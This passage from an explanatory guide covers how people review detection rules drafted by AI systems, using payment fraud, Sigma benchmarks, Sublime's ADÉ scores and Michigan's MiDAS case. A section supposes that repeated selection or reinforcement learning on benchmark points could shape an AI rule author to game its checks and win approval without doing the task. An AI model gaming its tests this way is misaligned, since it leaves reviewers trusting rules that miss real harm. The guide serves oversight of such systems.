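# Reviewing AI-written detection rules: how to catch a rule that serves the wrong objective

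## What a detection rule is and what its approval decides

A detection rule is a written condition that a computer checks against each event in a stream, together with an action to take when the condition matches. The event may be an email, a card payment or a line in a server's log, and the action may be to block it, hold it or alert an analyst. Spam filters, payment firms and security teams all use these rules, usually alongside statistical models that give each event a score. Rules are attractive partly because a person can read them and see why they matched.

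People have written most of these rules by hand, although programs could generate intrusion signatures by the 2000s. People can no longer write them fast enough. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the US National Vulnerability Database listed more than 15 times as many high-severity software flaws as an internal team at Amazon Web Services could write rules for. Amazon now has large language models draft many of these rules. Google offers customers a comparable tool, which extracts threat intelligence and drafts rules from it, according to Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent*.

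An AI system (the AI author) drafts or changes a rule, and a person (the reviewer) approves, amends or rejects the draft before it runs. The reviewer has to judge whether the rule serves its stated objective, which is what the organisation says the rule is for and how much harm it says each kind of error does. A rule can have correct syntax and good test results and still serve a different objective, such as shortening the queue of alerts.

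### The parts of a rule

An invented payment firm handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The AI that writes its detection rules proposes one that declines large online payments from new accounts when the countries on the payment do not match, such as a card from one country and a delivery address in another. The rule exempts merchants on a trusted list.

The rule's data source is the firm's payment records, which must include the account's age and both countries, because a condition on an empty field never matches. The conditions are that the payment is large, the account is new and the countries differ, and all three must hold. "Large" and "new" will be numbers in the version that runs, and changing either number changes which payments are declined. The trusted list is an exclusion, a clause that exempts some events from the rule even when every condition holds.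 The action is to decline the payment. A milder action under the same conditions, such as sending the payment to an analyst, would have quite different consequences. Scope defines where the rule applies, which here is to online payments and not to those made in shops. Priority determines which rule takes effect when two rules with different actions match the same payment.

Real rules can be shorter than that. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on AI-written rules, includes one that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to find misuse of "at", a Linux command that schedules another command to run later. Attackers use it to keep access to a machine. The rule is in Sigma, an open format that security teams translate into the query languages of different products. Its data source is the log of newly started processes on Linux machines. It matches when the program's path ends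 in "/at" and the command line contains one of three fragments, such as a pipe symbol followed by "at". The rule has medium severity and no exclusions, and the product that runs it determines the action.

Even a text this short can contain a fault. When someone pipes a command into "at", the pipe symbol appears in the shell's command line but not in that of the "at" process the shell starts. A rule that requires both the "at" process and a pipe in one log entry will therefore tend to miss the pattern its title describes. The agent also submitted a version in KQL, Microsoft's query language for logs, which has the opposite fault because one of its alternatives matches every use of "at", harmless or not.

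### Counting the errors

The AI that wrote the payment firm's rule reports that the rule would decline 300 payments a day, 240 of them fraudulent. These figures and the firm's daily totals are enough to calculate the basic measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Payment rule, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all events that are harmful | 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1% |
| False positives | harmless events that a rule flags | 300 − 240 = 60 |
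| Misses | harmful events that no rule flags | 1,000 − 240 = 760, if this is the only rule |
| Precision | share of flagged events that are harmful | 240 of 300, or 80% |
| Recall | share of harmful events that rules flag | 240 of 1,000, or 24% |

The proposal's headline figure is 80% precision. Precision is calculated only from the payments the rule declined, so it doesn't show that the rule lets three quarters of the fraud through. Reporting only recall would also be misleading, because a rule that declined every payment would have a recall of 100%.

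Because fraud is rare, even a small increase in the share of harmless payments declined can sharply reduce precision. Harmless payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, and the proposed rule declines about one harmless payment in 16,650. If someone loosened the rule so that it declined one in 1,000 but stopped the same 240 frauds, it would decline 999 harmless payments a day, and precision would fall to about 19%.

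Whether false positives or missed detections matter more depends on the objective. Garg and colleagues put precision first for Amazon's rules because a false positive there marks an ordinary user as a bad actor. A hospital monitoring its network for ransomware might well accept more false positives to miss fewer attacks.

### How an AI author drafts a rule

Amazon's RuleForge writes rules that recognise web requests exploiting a known software flaw. It is a good example to follow from start to finish, because Garg and colleagues give the thresholds at each stage.

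RuleForge first reads a structured description of the flaw, usually with examples of malicious requests. It then drafts five candidate rules in parallel, with different randomness settings, and may revise each candidate up to five times. Other AI authors start from a prose threat report or a malware sample.

A draft rule first has to be valid in its format, which is largely a solved problem. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes AutoSigma, a system that writes Sigma rules. It produced 21 valid rules out of 24 from one threat report. When a second language model judged the drafts, the share of valid rules rose to 100%.

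Testing whether the rule works is harder. RuleForge has a language model invent ten web requests, seven malicious and three harmless, and passes any rule that classifies at least eight correctly. The threshold allows for the model sometimes mislabelling its own test cases, but it also means that a rule can wrongly flag two of the three harmless requests and still pass. A language model acting as judge then estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests, and the probability that it detects something that merely tends to accompany the attack. In a trial on fifty flaws, adding this judge cut false positives by 67% without losing any good rules. But when the team compared its reasoning with that of human experts on nine rules, the judge was overconfident on three and missed limitations that the experts had seen. The judge also comes from the same model family as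 the model that writes the rules, and Garg and colleagues warn that it may favour its own family's work.

The next step is replay, which runs the proposed rule over stored events to see what it would have flagged. For rules that do not inspect the body of a request, where Amazon sees the highest risk of false positives, RuleForge uses a sample of up to five billion records of real traffic a month. A rule goes forward if it matches between 10 and 500 internet addresses and threat-intelligence sources already list more than 70% of them as malicious. Commercial products also use replay. Mars Security turns a new advisory into a rule within minutes and runs each rule over 30 days of the customer's past data before deployment, according to SC Media's *Mars Security launches real-time threat intelligence to detection platform* (2026).

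When a draft fails a check, the AI author receives the reason, revises the rule and tries again. For example, Botelho (2026), in *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, had Claude write eight rules from a malware analysis and then run the malware on a test machine. Four of the rules did not fire. After Claude investigated the failures and changed the rules, all eight fired. This is good evidence that the rules match this one sample, but it doesn't show how often they would also match harmless programs.

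A person then reviews the rules that survive. At Amazon, each rule arrives as a separate code review, and security engineers assess its correctness and likely false positives. Their comments inform later drafting. Amazon limits how many flaws enter the system so that reviewers can keep up, which suggests that human attention is now the scarce resource.

Some organisations will not keep a person at that last step. *Prophet launches AI Detection Engineer for security teams* (Tarre, 2026) describes a product that finds gaps in a customer's coverage, writes and tunes rules, and tests each rule on historical data before proposing it. The product has been on general sale since July 2026. Customers can start by reviewing every proposal and automate more later if they choose.

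### How good the drafts are

CTI-REALM, a benchmark Chakraborty and colleagues published in March 2026, tests this drafting work from start to finish. An agent receives a short task, such as writing a rule for the misuse of the "at" command. It can search 37 public threat reports and run queries on logs that contain one to three days of ordinary activity along with real attacks the team staged on isolated machines. It must produce a Sigma rule and a working KQL query.

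The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.35 of it is for how the agent worked. Choosing relevant threat reports earns up to 0.125, naming the right attack techniques 0.075, finding the right log tables 0.10, and running at least two successful queries 0.05. The remaining 0.65 is for the result, and it comes partly from a language model's assessment of the Sigma rule and partly from the query's F1 score. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it stays low if either one is low. The payment firm's rule, at 80% precision and 24% recall, would have an F1 of 0.37, and the query for "at" got 0.35.

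Of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.637 and OpenAI's O4-Mini lowest at 0.360. These totals somewhat overstate the quality of the rules, since Opus 4.6 earned about 76% of the points for working method but only about 57% of the points for the detection itself. The average score across all models was 0.585 on Linux tasks, 0.517 on Microsoft's container service and 0.282 on its wider cloud, where an agent has to connect traces from several logs. Scores also varied greatly from task to task. Opus 4.6 scored anywhere from 0 to 0.94 in repeated runs on 25 of the tasks, so a reviewer can infer little about a particular rule from a model's average.

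Newer systems do better. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* blog post, updated after a test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a top score of 0.685. In July 2026, *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reported a 72.1% success rate for a system that coordinates several models. The benchmark gives partial credit, so this more likely means an average score of 0.721 than 72 sound rules in every hundred. Stronger models have come out since.

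*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger et al., 2025) compares an AI author's rules with those of human experts. In November 2026 the threat-intelligence company GreyNoise launched an index of 46 models on 145 defensive problems. GreyNoise runs each submitted rule against recorded data that it has already labelled.

Based on these results, a current AI author usually produces a working draft, though often an imperfect one. The results are a poor guide to how a rule will behave in a particular organisation. One to three days of logs are too few to show how often a rule would misfire over a quarter of normal business, with its month-end payment runs and software updates. Microsoft itself recommends human review before such rules go into operation.

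### Approving a rule and approving an action

Many safeguards for AI systems have a person approve individual actions. If the payment firm worked that way, its AI would need approval for each decline, about 300 times a day. At two minutes each, the reviews would take ten hours. The reviewer would see the amount, the customer and the merchant, and a wrong answer would stop one customer from making one purchase.

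Approving the rule replaces all of those answers with one. If the reported figures hold for a year, the rule will decline 109,500 payments, 21,900 of them legitimate, and no one will check them individually beforehand. Someone who reviewed each decline would have hundreds of chances a day to notice their own misunderstanding, but someone who approves a rule may not see it again unless another review is arranged.

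A reviewer can check a rule more thoroughly than a single decision. A rule is a fixed text that gives the same answer for the same event and the same lists, whereas a language model deciding case by case may not. The reviewer can read the whole rule, replay it over last month's payments, or run it in shadow mode, which records matches on live events without acting on them. An hour of checking is reasonable for a rule that produces 109,500 declines, but a person approving a single payment while the customer waits can't take that long.

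However, the approval covers more than the rule's text. It also covers future payments, including kinds that did not exist in the stored data, and whatever the rule refers to. If an employee adds a merchant to the trusted list next month, the rule will treat that merchant's payments differently even though its approved wording hasn't changed. The firm can withdraw a bad rule, and products like Prophet's include a way to roll changes back, but withdrawal only stops future matches. Customers the rule has already turned away may have gone elsewhere.

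If Prophet's customers choose greater automation, nobody approves individual rules, because someone has already approved the AI author and its automatic checks for every rule it later writes.

### Three ways a rule comes to serve the wrong objective

A rule can be wrong because of a simple mistake, like the misplaced pipe symbol in the rule for "at". The harder cases are rules that work as designed but serve the wrong objective. These arise in three ways, which call for different checks.

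One reason a rule may serve the wrong objective is that the organisation measured its objective badly. It wants less harm from fraud or intrusion but finds this hard to count, so it gives the AI author a measure that is easier to obtain. Amazon's replay test, for example, requires that threat-intelligence sources already list most of the addresses a rule matches. This is a sensible guard against flagging ordinary users, but a rule that recognised a new attacker working from unlisted addresses would also fail, so the test favours rules that catch known attackers. The AI author does nothing wrong in such a case, since it meets the target it was given.

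The evidence behind the rule may also have been narrow, or someone may have tampered with it. *The Real Reason You Won't Hand the Work to AI*, by the security company Huntress, gives an example of narrow evidence. An attacker had used a stolen Microsoft 365 session to take over an account without setting off any rule, and an engineer asked an AI model what should have caught it. The model proposed a rule on an application identifier that appeared in the compromised mailbox and was uncommon in that organisation. The identifier belonged to the desktop version of Outlook, which shows up in legitimate activity at more than 17% of Huntress's customers. The model was right about the one organisation but lacked data from the others. The engineer then ran the same query across all customers and found an identifier that appeared at only three of them and was used only to rewrite inbox rules. Huntress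 built a live rule on that identifier, which has so far made two correct detections and produced no false positives. An attacker who can influence the events the AI author learns from can do similar damage deliberately, by making harmful activity look ordinary.

The third possibility is that training or repeated selection has shaped the AI author to pass tests or win approval. Selection can do this without training. RuleForge makes five candidates, revises each up to five times against the same checks, and adjusts its drafting to reviewers' comments. A person sees only the drafts that pass, and with so many attempts, a bad draft has many chances to pass if the checks are weak. Training could have a deeper effect. Chakraborty and colleagues offer their benchmark's scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earned it points. Running two successful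 queries earns 0.05 whether or not they help find the attack, and a Sigma rule also earns points when a language model rates it well. Neither paper reports an AI author that learned to exploit its checks, so the argument here is based only on how these systems work.

The payment rule shows why a reviewer needs to tell these apart. It might exclude trusted merchants because the firm scores the rule's AI author on complaints, and large merchants complain the most. The stored payments might happen to contain no fraud at those merchants, or fraudsters might have kept their activity there quiet until the list was in place. Or earlier drafts without the exclusion may have been rejected, and the draft with it approved. The clause would read the same in every case, so to identify the cause, the reviewer needs to know how the firm scores the author, which payments the author saw, and what happened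 to its earlier drafts.

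## Writing down the objective before reading the rule

A proposed rule usually comes with figures from its AI author or the automatic checks. The payment firm's reviewer sees 80% precision first and may start asking whether 80% is good, although nobody at the firm decided to maximise precision. To avoid this, the reviewer can write a short acceptance statement before opening the draft, setting out what the rule has to achieve and what would count as failure. This usually takes more than one person, because the fraud team knows what a missed fraud costs, while the people who answer complaints know more about the harm caused by a wrong decline.

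| Part of the statement | The payment firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | payments that the cardholder did not authorise |
| Cost of a miss | $150, the average loss on a fraudulent payment |
| Cost of a false positive | $20, for the lost fee, the support call and the chance that the customer leaves |
| Who must not be burdened | new customers who live abroad or send goods abroad must have a way to complete a purchase |
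| What would prove failure | after a month, fraud losses have fallen by less than $20,000 a day, or the rule declines more than 200 legitimate payments a day |

The wording of the harm determines which cases it covers. "Payments that the cardholder did not authorise" leaves out purchases that customers made, regretted and then disputed, while a count of disputes would include them.

The entry on burden is there because an average can hide a concentrated harm. The draft rule wrongly declines only 60 of almost a million payments a day, but all 60 come from new customers whose payments involve two countries, such as someone who has just emigrated and still uses a card from home. Outside the trusted merchants, the rule declines every large purchase such a customer makes. A reviewer who had only the average might well approve the rule as it stands, but one who had written the entry on burden would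 probably ask for a milder action, such as an identity check.

An AI author can't work out these costs from the payment data, because they depend on the business. According to Stripe's *How to evaluate a fraud provider*, a software company loses little on each fraudulent sale and may let some through to keep legitimate revenue, while a seller of luxury goods may need stricter controls.

### How precise a rule has to be

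The two costs determine the lowest precision at which a rule is worth running. Call the cost of a miss c_miss and the cost of a false positive c_FP, and suppose the rule declines n payments with precision p. It stops np frauds, which saves np × c_miss. It also declines n(1 − p) legitimate payments, which costs n(1 − p) × c_FP. The rule at least pays for itself when

p × c_miss ≥ (1 − p) × c_FP

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (c_miss + c_FP) ≥ c_FP, and therefore

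p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_miss)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. With $20 for a wrong decline and $150 for a missed fraud, it is 20/170, or about 12%. The firm gains from the rule if at least one decline in every eight or nine stops a fraud. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same threshold for single decisions, as the probability of harm above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting.

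At 80% precision, the draft rule is far above break-even. It saves $36,000 a day in fraud and costs $1,200 in wrong declines, a net gain of $34,800. However, the 760 frauds it misses cost $114,000 a day, so the high precision may mean the rule is too narrow. A broader version that stopped 480 frauds and wrongly declined 1,000 payments would have a precision of only 32%, but its net gain would be $52,000 a day.

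Break-even precision also applies to each change in a rule. The broader version adds 240 frauds and 940 wrong declines, so the added declines are about 20% precise, which is above break-even. The loosened rule from the previous section is also above break-even, with an overall precision of 19%, but the loosening added 939 wrong declines and stopped no further fraud. The loosening therefore costs $18,780 a day, which can't be seen from the rule's overall precision.

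It is easy to fill in the costs incorrectly. Elkan's example is the cost table that comes with a well-known set of German loan data. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The mistake comes from counting a missed profit as a loss in one box without counting the profit as a gain in another. The payment firm can likewise count its fee on a legitimate payment as a cost of declining or as a gain from approving, but not as both.

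A single average cost may also be too crude. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing and approving have the same expected value when the probability of fraud is (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x), and above that threshold the bank does better to refuse. The threshold is about 34% for a $20 payment, 12% for $150 and 4% for $1,000, so the bank does better to refuse a $1,000 payment even if it is 95% likely to be legitimate.

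This makes financial sense for the bank, but it would be hard on customers who make large purchases, since nearly everyone it turned away would be honest. The bank's calculation includes their inconvenience only to the extent that it costs the bank money, so the acceptance statement needs a separate entry on who must not be burdened.

### A score that favours narrow rules

Sublime Security, an email security company, has an AI called ADÉ (Automated Detection Engineer) that writes rules to flag malicious emails. A person reviews the rules. In September 2025 the company published a careful evaluation of ADÉ, which illustrates how a reasonable-looking score can rank the less useful rule higher.

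*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* describes a test in which researchers took rules that Sublime's experts had written and hid them from ADÉ one at a time. For each hidden rule, they gave ADÉ one malicious email that the rule would have caught and asked for a new rule. They then ran both rules over about 45,000 emails that customers had submitted over 14 days, and labelled the relevant ones by hand as malicious or harmless.

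The team scored the accuracy of each rule as follows:

Score = ½ × (TP/(TP + FP) + unique TP/(TP + FP))

TP (true positives) is the number of malicious emails the rule flags, and FP is the number of false positives. Unique TP is the number of malicious emails that the rule flags and no other rule in Sublime's collection does. So the score is the average of ordinary precision and a second fraction that is higher when the rule catches malicious emails the other rules miss.

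| Rule and author | Malicious emails found | False positives | Found by no other rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail, human | 304 | 40 | 264 | 0.826 |
| Fake voicemail, ADÉ | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.917 |
| Coinbase impersonation, human | 33 | 2 | 31 | 0.914 |
| Coinbase impersonation, ADÉ | 116 | 16 | 75 | 0.723 |
| Mismatched reply address, human | 1,557 | 1 | 793 | 0.754 |
| Mismatched reply address, ADÉ | 35 | 0 | 4 | 0.557 |

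The "fake voicemail" rules are meant to detect emails disguised as voicemail notifications to steal passwords. The human-written rule flagged 344 emails, 304 of them malicious and 264 of those unique, so it scored 0.826, the average of 304/344 and 264/344. ADÉ's rule flagged six emails, all malicious and five of them unique, so it scored higher, at 0.917, the average of 6/6 and 5/6, even though it found about one-fiftieth as much malicious email.

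This happens because the score, like precision, doesn't count misses. A rule that matched a single malicious email, which no other rule caught, would get a perfect 1. The score can even fall when a rule catches more malicious emails. An email that another rule also catches adds one to both fractions' denominators but to only one numerator, so it lowers any score above one half. The effect ran the other way for the Coinbase rules, where ADÉ wrote the broader rule. It found more than three times as many malicious emails as the human rule, and more than twice as many unique ones, but scored well below it.

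Over the eleven rules with published results, the averages are close, at 0.86 for the human rules and 0.83 for ADÉ's, but the human rules made 3,345 correct matches in total, compared with 740 for ADÉ's.

A reviewer with an acceptance statement could settle the voicemail case by comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false positive. The human rule catches 259 more malicious emails that no other rule finds, but produces 40 more false positives. ADÉ's rule would be the better choice only if a false positive were at least about six and a half times as harmful as a miss. That could be true for some rules, but it seems unlikely for one that looks for password theft.

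Sublime's team acknowledges that ADÉ's rules are narrower and gives a good reason. ADÉ saw one message, while the experts drew on a large collection and set out to cover a whole pattern of behaviour, so the comparison is a poor measure of what ADÉ could do with more data. But a reviewer has to judge the rule ADÉ wrote, and a narrow rule leaves the same gap in detection whatever made it narrow.

The team also notes that these rules usually trigger further examination by a model or an analyst and don't block anything themselves, so nobody expects perfect precision. This is a weak defence of the score, because when false positives do less harm, the break-even precision falls, which favours the broader rule. Catching 259 malicious emails is worth examining forty extra ones. The team is right that misses are generally very hard to count, but a reviewer can estimate them. In this test, the human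 rule's matches show that ADÉ's rule missed at least 298 malicious emails.

ADÉ also receives feedback on its true and false positives while it drafts, and revises until the results are acceptable. Narrowing a rule is an easy way to improve those results, even for an AI author with no tendency to game its tests.

### Other stand-in measures

People use Sublime's score in place of the objective because it is easier to obtain. One way to examine a stand-in measure like this is to imagine the worst rule that would still get a perfect result, which for Sublime's score is a rule that catches only one email.

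If the objective is valid syntax, a rule that matches every event could meet it. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) tested several models on 188 tasks in writing Sigma rules. Its syntax score awards two points for each of five elements, such as a title and a non-empty condition. One task was to detect someone using curl, a data-transfer program, to read files on the same machine. The reference rule requires that the program is curl and that the command contains "file:///". The open model gpt-oss:20b wrote a rule with only the "file:///" condition, which would also match other programs. The rule scored 10 out of 10 for both syntax and using suitable fields, but 4 for selectivity. Llama 4 averaged 9.09 for syntax but only 6.98 for the logic of its detections.

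The selectivity mark is itself a proxy, because a language model assigned it by comparing each rule with the reference, and nobody ran the rules on real events to see what they matched.

Similarity to the source report is an even weaker guide. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* measures the relevancy of AutoSigma's rules with BERTScore, which represents the words of two texts as vectors and calculates how closely they match. AutoSigma scored 80.4 with a cloud model and 77.7 with a small local one, while a rival system, LLMCloudHunter, scored 76.4. But only 78% of the local version's rules were valid, compared with 94% of LLMCloudHunter's, and the invalid rules could not run.

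A rule can repeat a report's vocabulary and still have the wrong logic. Changing "and" to "or" may make a precise rule useless while leaving almost all of its words the same. The comparison with LLMCloudHunter also includes a more direct test of whether a generated rule's logic is equivalent to a reference rule's. AutoSigma's cloud version did better there too, at 83% against LLMCloudHunter's 74%. But none of the seven measures in that comparison counts how many harmless events the rules would flag.

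One stand-in security teams use for the objective is low alert volume, because every alert takes an analyst's time. But a rule that never matches produces no alerts, and an exclusion reduces them whether or not the excluded events are harmless. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports a related warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. If managers judge analysts by how many tickets they process or how fast, the analysts have a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives without investigating. Chismon also warns against counting detection rules. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* explains that counting them encourages people to write many poor ones. An AI can write rules far faster than an analyst, so a rule-count target would probably do more damage if it applied to an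 AI.

Payment firms often track chargebacks, the refunds that banks impose when cardholders dispute a payment. A declined payment can't lead to a chargeback, so a rule that declined everything would eliminate them. The draft payment rule and its loosened version would look the same on this measure, although the loosened one turns away many more legitimate customers. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* recommends tracking chargebacks together with the rates of fraud, false positives and approvals, because improving one alone tends to make the others worse.

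Stand-ins are still useful for rejecting rules. A rule with invalid syntax cannot run, so it makes sense to discard it before a person spends time on it. But stand-ins are misleading when someone uses them to choose between rules that do run, or to conclude that a rule is good.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. People wrote its rules, not an AI, but the agency approved rules that detected something other than fraud, and it applied them to tens of thousands of cases.

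Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment resulting from an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains that MiDAS compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with the benefits people received in that quarter. When an employer gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would therefore seem to have earned wages while claiming.

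MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If the person didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, the system treated them as having intended to deceive. Because MiDAS reviewed six years of claims, many people had stopped receiving benefits by then and no longer checked their online accounts. Those who did reply chose from a list of reasons, and three of the options, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of fraud even if the person had denied giving false information. The system had no way to determine whether someone had meant to mislead the agency.

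People had to repay the benefits with a penalty of two to four times the amount, plus interest of 1% a month. If they didn't pay, the agency could take the money from their tax refunds and wages. The agency billed one claimant, Grant Bauserman, $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency seized his tax refund and later concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits.

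The revenue would have made MiDAS look successful. In *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a briefing for the state legislature, Gielczyk (2019) reports that annual revenue from penalties and interest rose from $13.1 million in 2009–10 to $61.0 million in 2015–16. More than half of the increase came after MiDAS started. The account also receives payments from employers, and nobody knows how much of the growth came from people who had done nothing wrong.

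According to the court's opinion, staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive, and a contractor, CSG, recommended automation partly to overcome that reluctance. Revenue may therefore not have been the aim. In hindsight, the staff's reluctance guarded against false positives.

The agency later reviewed its findings, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone. They also reversed 44% of another 22,589 cases, in which the computer had raised the issue and an investigator had then handled it. An earlier review of over 22,000 cases had found an error rate of 93%, according to Gielczyk. How many cases count as automatic depends on the definition,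 since the agency also estimated that full "auto-adjudication" accounted for only about 14.8% of its decisions.

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, although the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. It did not help enough, partly because staff could apply the same decision trees as the computer, and those who accepted the system's definition of the evidence repeated its mistake. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for the cases with staff involvement and traces 72% of the reversals to the averaging of wages over a quarter.

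In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore identified overpayments correctly much more often than the reversal rates suggest. The agency had treated overpayment and silence as stand-ins for intent.

Break-even precision gives some idea of how far the system was from acceptable. If the reviews were right, about 15% of the computer's findings were correct. That would pass the payment firm's 12% threshold, but a false accusation of fraud costs far more than a declined payment. Suppose a missed fraud costs the state the amount overpaid, and a false finding costs the claimant a penalty of four times that amount. The break-even precision is then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Both the 15% for the computer's findings and the 56% for findings that involved an investigator are well below that.

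An acceptance statement for MiDAS would have started with the harm to prevent, which was intentional deception. Anyone who compared that line with the decision trees could have seen, without any data on error rates, that the trees contained no evidence of intent. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, that his recommendation against using the trees for fraud findings went unheeded. The agency's director turned off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often.

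By then the system had been running for almost two years. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. If the agency had set a maximum reversal rate at the start and had staff re-examine a few hundred random findings each month, it would probably have found the problem within weeks.

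## Reading the rule clause by clause

With the acceptance statement written, the reviewer can open the draft. It is best to start with the logic and leave the title, comments and test figures for later, because only the logic determines what the rule will match. The reviewer takes one clause at a time:

- For each condition, what does it test, does an opponent control the field it reads, and does it mark the harm itself or only something that often accompanies the harm?
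- For each exclusion, who benefits from it, and why is it there?
- Does the rule contain fixed dates, names or thresholds, or patterns with no limit on what they match?

### Conditions

| Condition in the payment rule | Can a fraudster control it? | Who else meets it? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is large | Yes, by making smaller purchases | Anyone buying something expensive |
| The account is new | Partly, by waiting or by taking over an older account | Every new customer |
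| The countries differ | Partly, since the fraudster picks the delivery address but the card's country comes with the stolen card | People who have moved, or who send gifts abroad |

A condition's wording may not show which data it tests. For example, "the countries differ" might compare the delivery country with the country of the bank that issued the card, or with the billing country the buyer typed in. A fraudster can type a billing country that matches the delivery address, so the reviewer needs to look up which field the rule reads.

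The harm in the acceptance statement is a payment that the cardholder did not authorise. None of the three conditions shows this directly, but no field in a payment record does, so this is not a reason to reject the rule. Because the conditions are indirect, the rule will flag some honest customers whose payments happen to meet them, and it will miss some fraud where the fraudster controls the fields it checks.

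Many rules can miss the activity they were written to catch. In *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023), Uetz, Herzog and colleagues examined 292 published Sigma rules for detecting malicious programs starting on Windows machines. For each rule, they tried to reproduce the activity it describes and confirm that the rule matched. They then looked for another way to do the same thing without triggering that rule or any additional one. They fully evaded 110 of the rules (38%) and partly evaded another 19 (7%). For 51 more (17%), they thought evasion might be possible but could not confirm it.

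The main reason is that many of these rules search the text of a command, which the attacker can reword. Uetz and colleagues think it impractical to write rules that cover every variation. This problem remains, though the percentages may have changed, because the rules date from February 2021 and volunteers continually revise the collection.

An evadable rule still catches attackers who make no effort to avoid it, and a reviewer who rejected every evadable rule would have few left. It makes more sense to distrust recall measured on past attacks. If the rule is public, anyone can read it, and the measured recall will be too high for an attacker who has.

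### Six principles for quieter rules

In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) measured how the choice of condition in a rule affects false positives. They worked with a commercial security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors other organisations' networks. Over 390 days, the rules covering two of its customers produced about 30 million alerts, but the SOC reported only 42 incidents.

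One noisy rule matches the default name that programs written in Go give when they request a web page. Some malware uses that default, but so do ordinary programs, and one of them can set off an alert with every request. Another rule fires when someone requests the administrator page of Adobe's ColdFusion software, even if the server doesn't run ColdFusion. The researchers suggest having the rule also check whether the server granted the request.

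The researchers derived six design principles from 54 noisy rules and interviews with two experts. They then labelled 182 rules by hand and compared rules for similar attacks to estimate how each principle affected the number of unnecessary alerts.

| Principle | Effect on unnecessary alerts |
|---|---|
| Match the malicious behaviour itself, not a proxy for it | 78% fewer, among 81 rules for attacks on public-facing software |
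| Alert only if the malicious action succeeded | 36% fewer, among 9 rules for a flaw in the Log4j software |
| Limit repeated alerts about the same activity | 99% fewer, among the same 9 rules |
| Add exceptions for known harmless causes | No significant effect, but only 8 of the 182 rules had any |
| Match the general form of an attack, not one variant | More alerts in three of the six groups |
| Match the pattern wherever it can appear | No significant effect |

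Some of these comparisons are small. The 99% figure, for example, comes from comparing six rules that limited repeated alerts with three that did not. The finding on general forms is also one-sided, because the analysis counted the extra alerts but not the extra attack variants that general forms are meant to catch. A reviewer can use break-even precision to weigh one against the other.

An analyst at the SOC then rewrote some of the noisiest rules to follow the principles. Over 27 days of live monitoring, the new versions produced 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a 98% drop. Lower alert volume alone proves little, but the new rules also caught the same successful attacks as the old ones in a public collection of labelled traffic. They no longer flagged a failed attempt at guessing passwords. That suits this SOC, which rarely reports failed attacks to its customers, but an organisation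 that wanted early warning would count it as a miss.

### Exclusions and the clause-removal test

Exclusions deserve more suspicion than conditions because they turn a rule off for events that otherwise look harmful. The payment rule's exclusion benefits merchants on the trusted list, who lose no sales to the rule. It also benefits fraudsters who buy from those merchants. To find out why the exclusion is there, the reviewer can ask whoever keeps the list how a merchant gets onto it.

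There are often good reasons for an exclusion, such as a harmless program that keeps setting off the rule. But Teuwen and Zambon point out that an attacker who knows about an exclusion can use it to avoid detection if it depends on something the attacker controls. They reproduce a published rule for suspicious program downloads that excludes several antivirus companies' addresses and a cloud-hosting domain where outside customers run their own applications. An attacker would have to break into an antivirus company to use its exclusion, but might need only an account to use the cloud-hosting one.

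The most direct way to find out what a clause does is to delete it and run the rule again on the same past events. If the payment firm deletes the trusted-merchant exclusion, the results per day are as follows:

| | With the exclusion | Without it | Exempted payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 300 | 900 | 600 |
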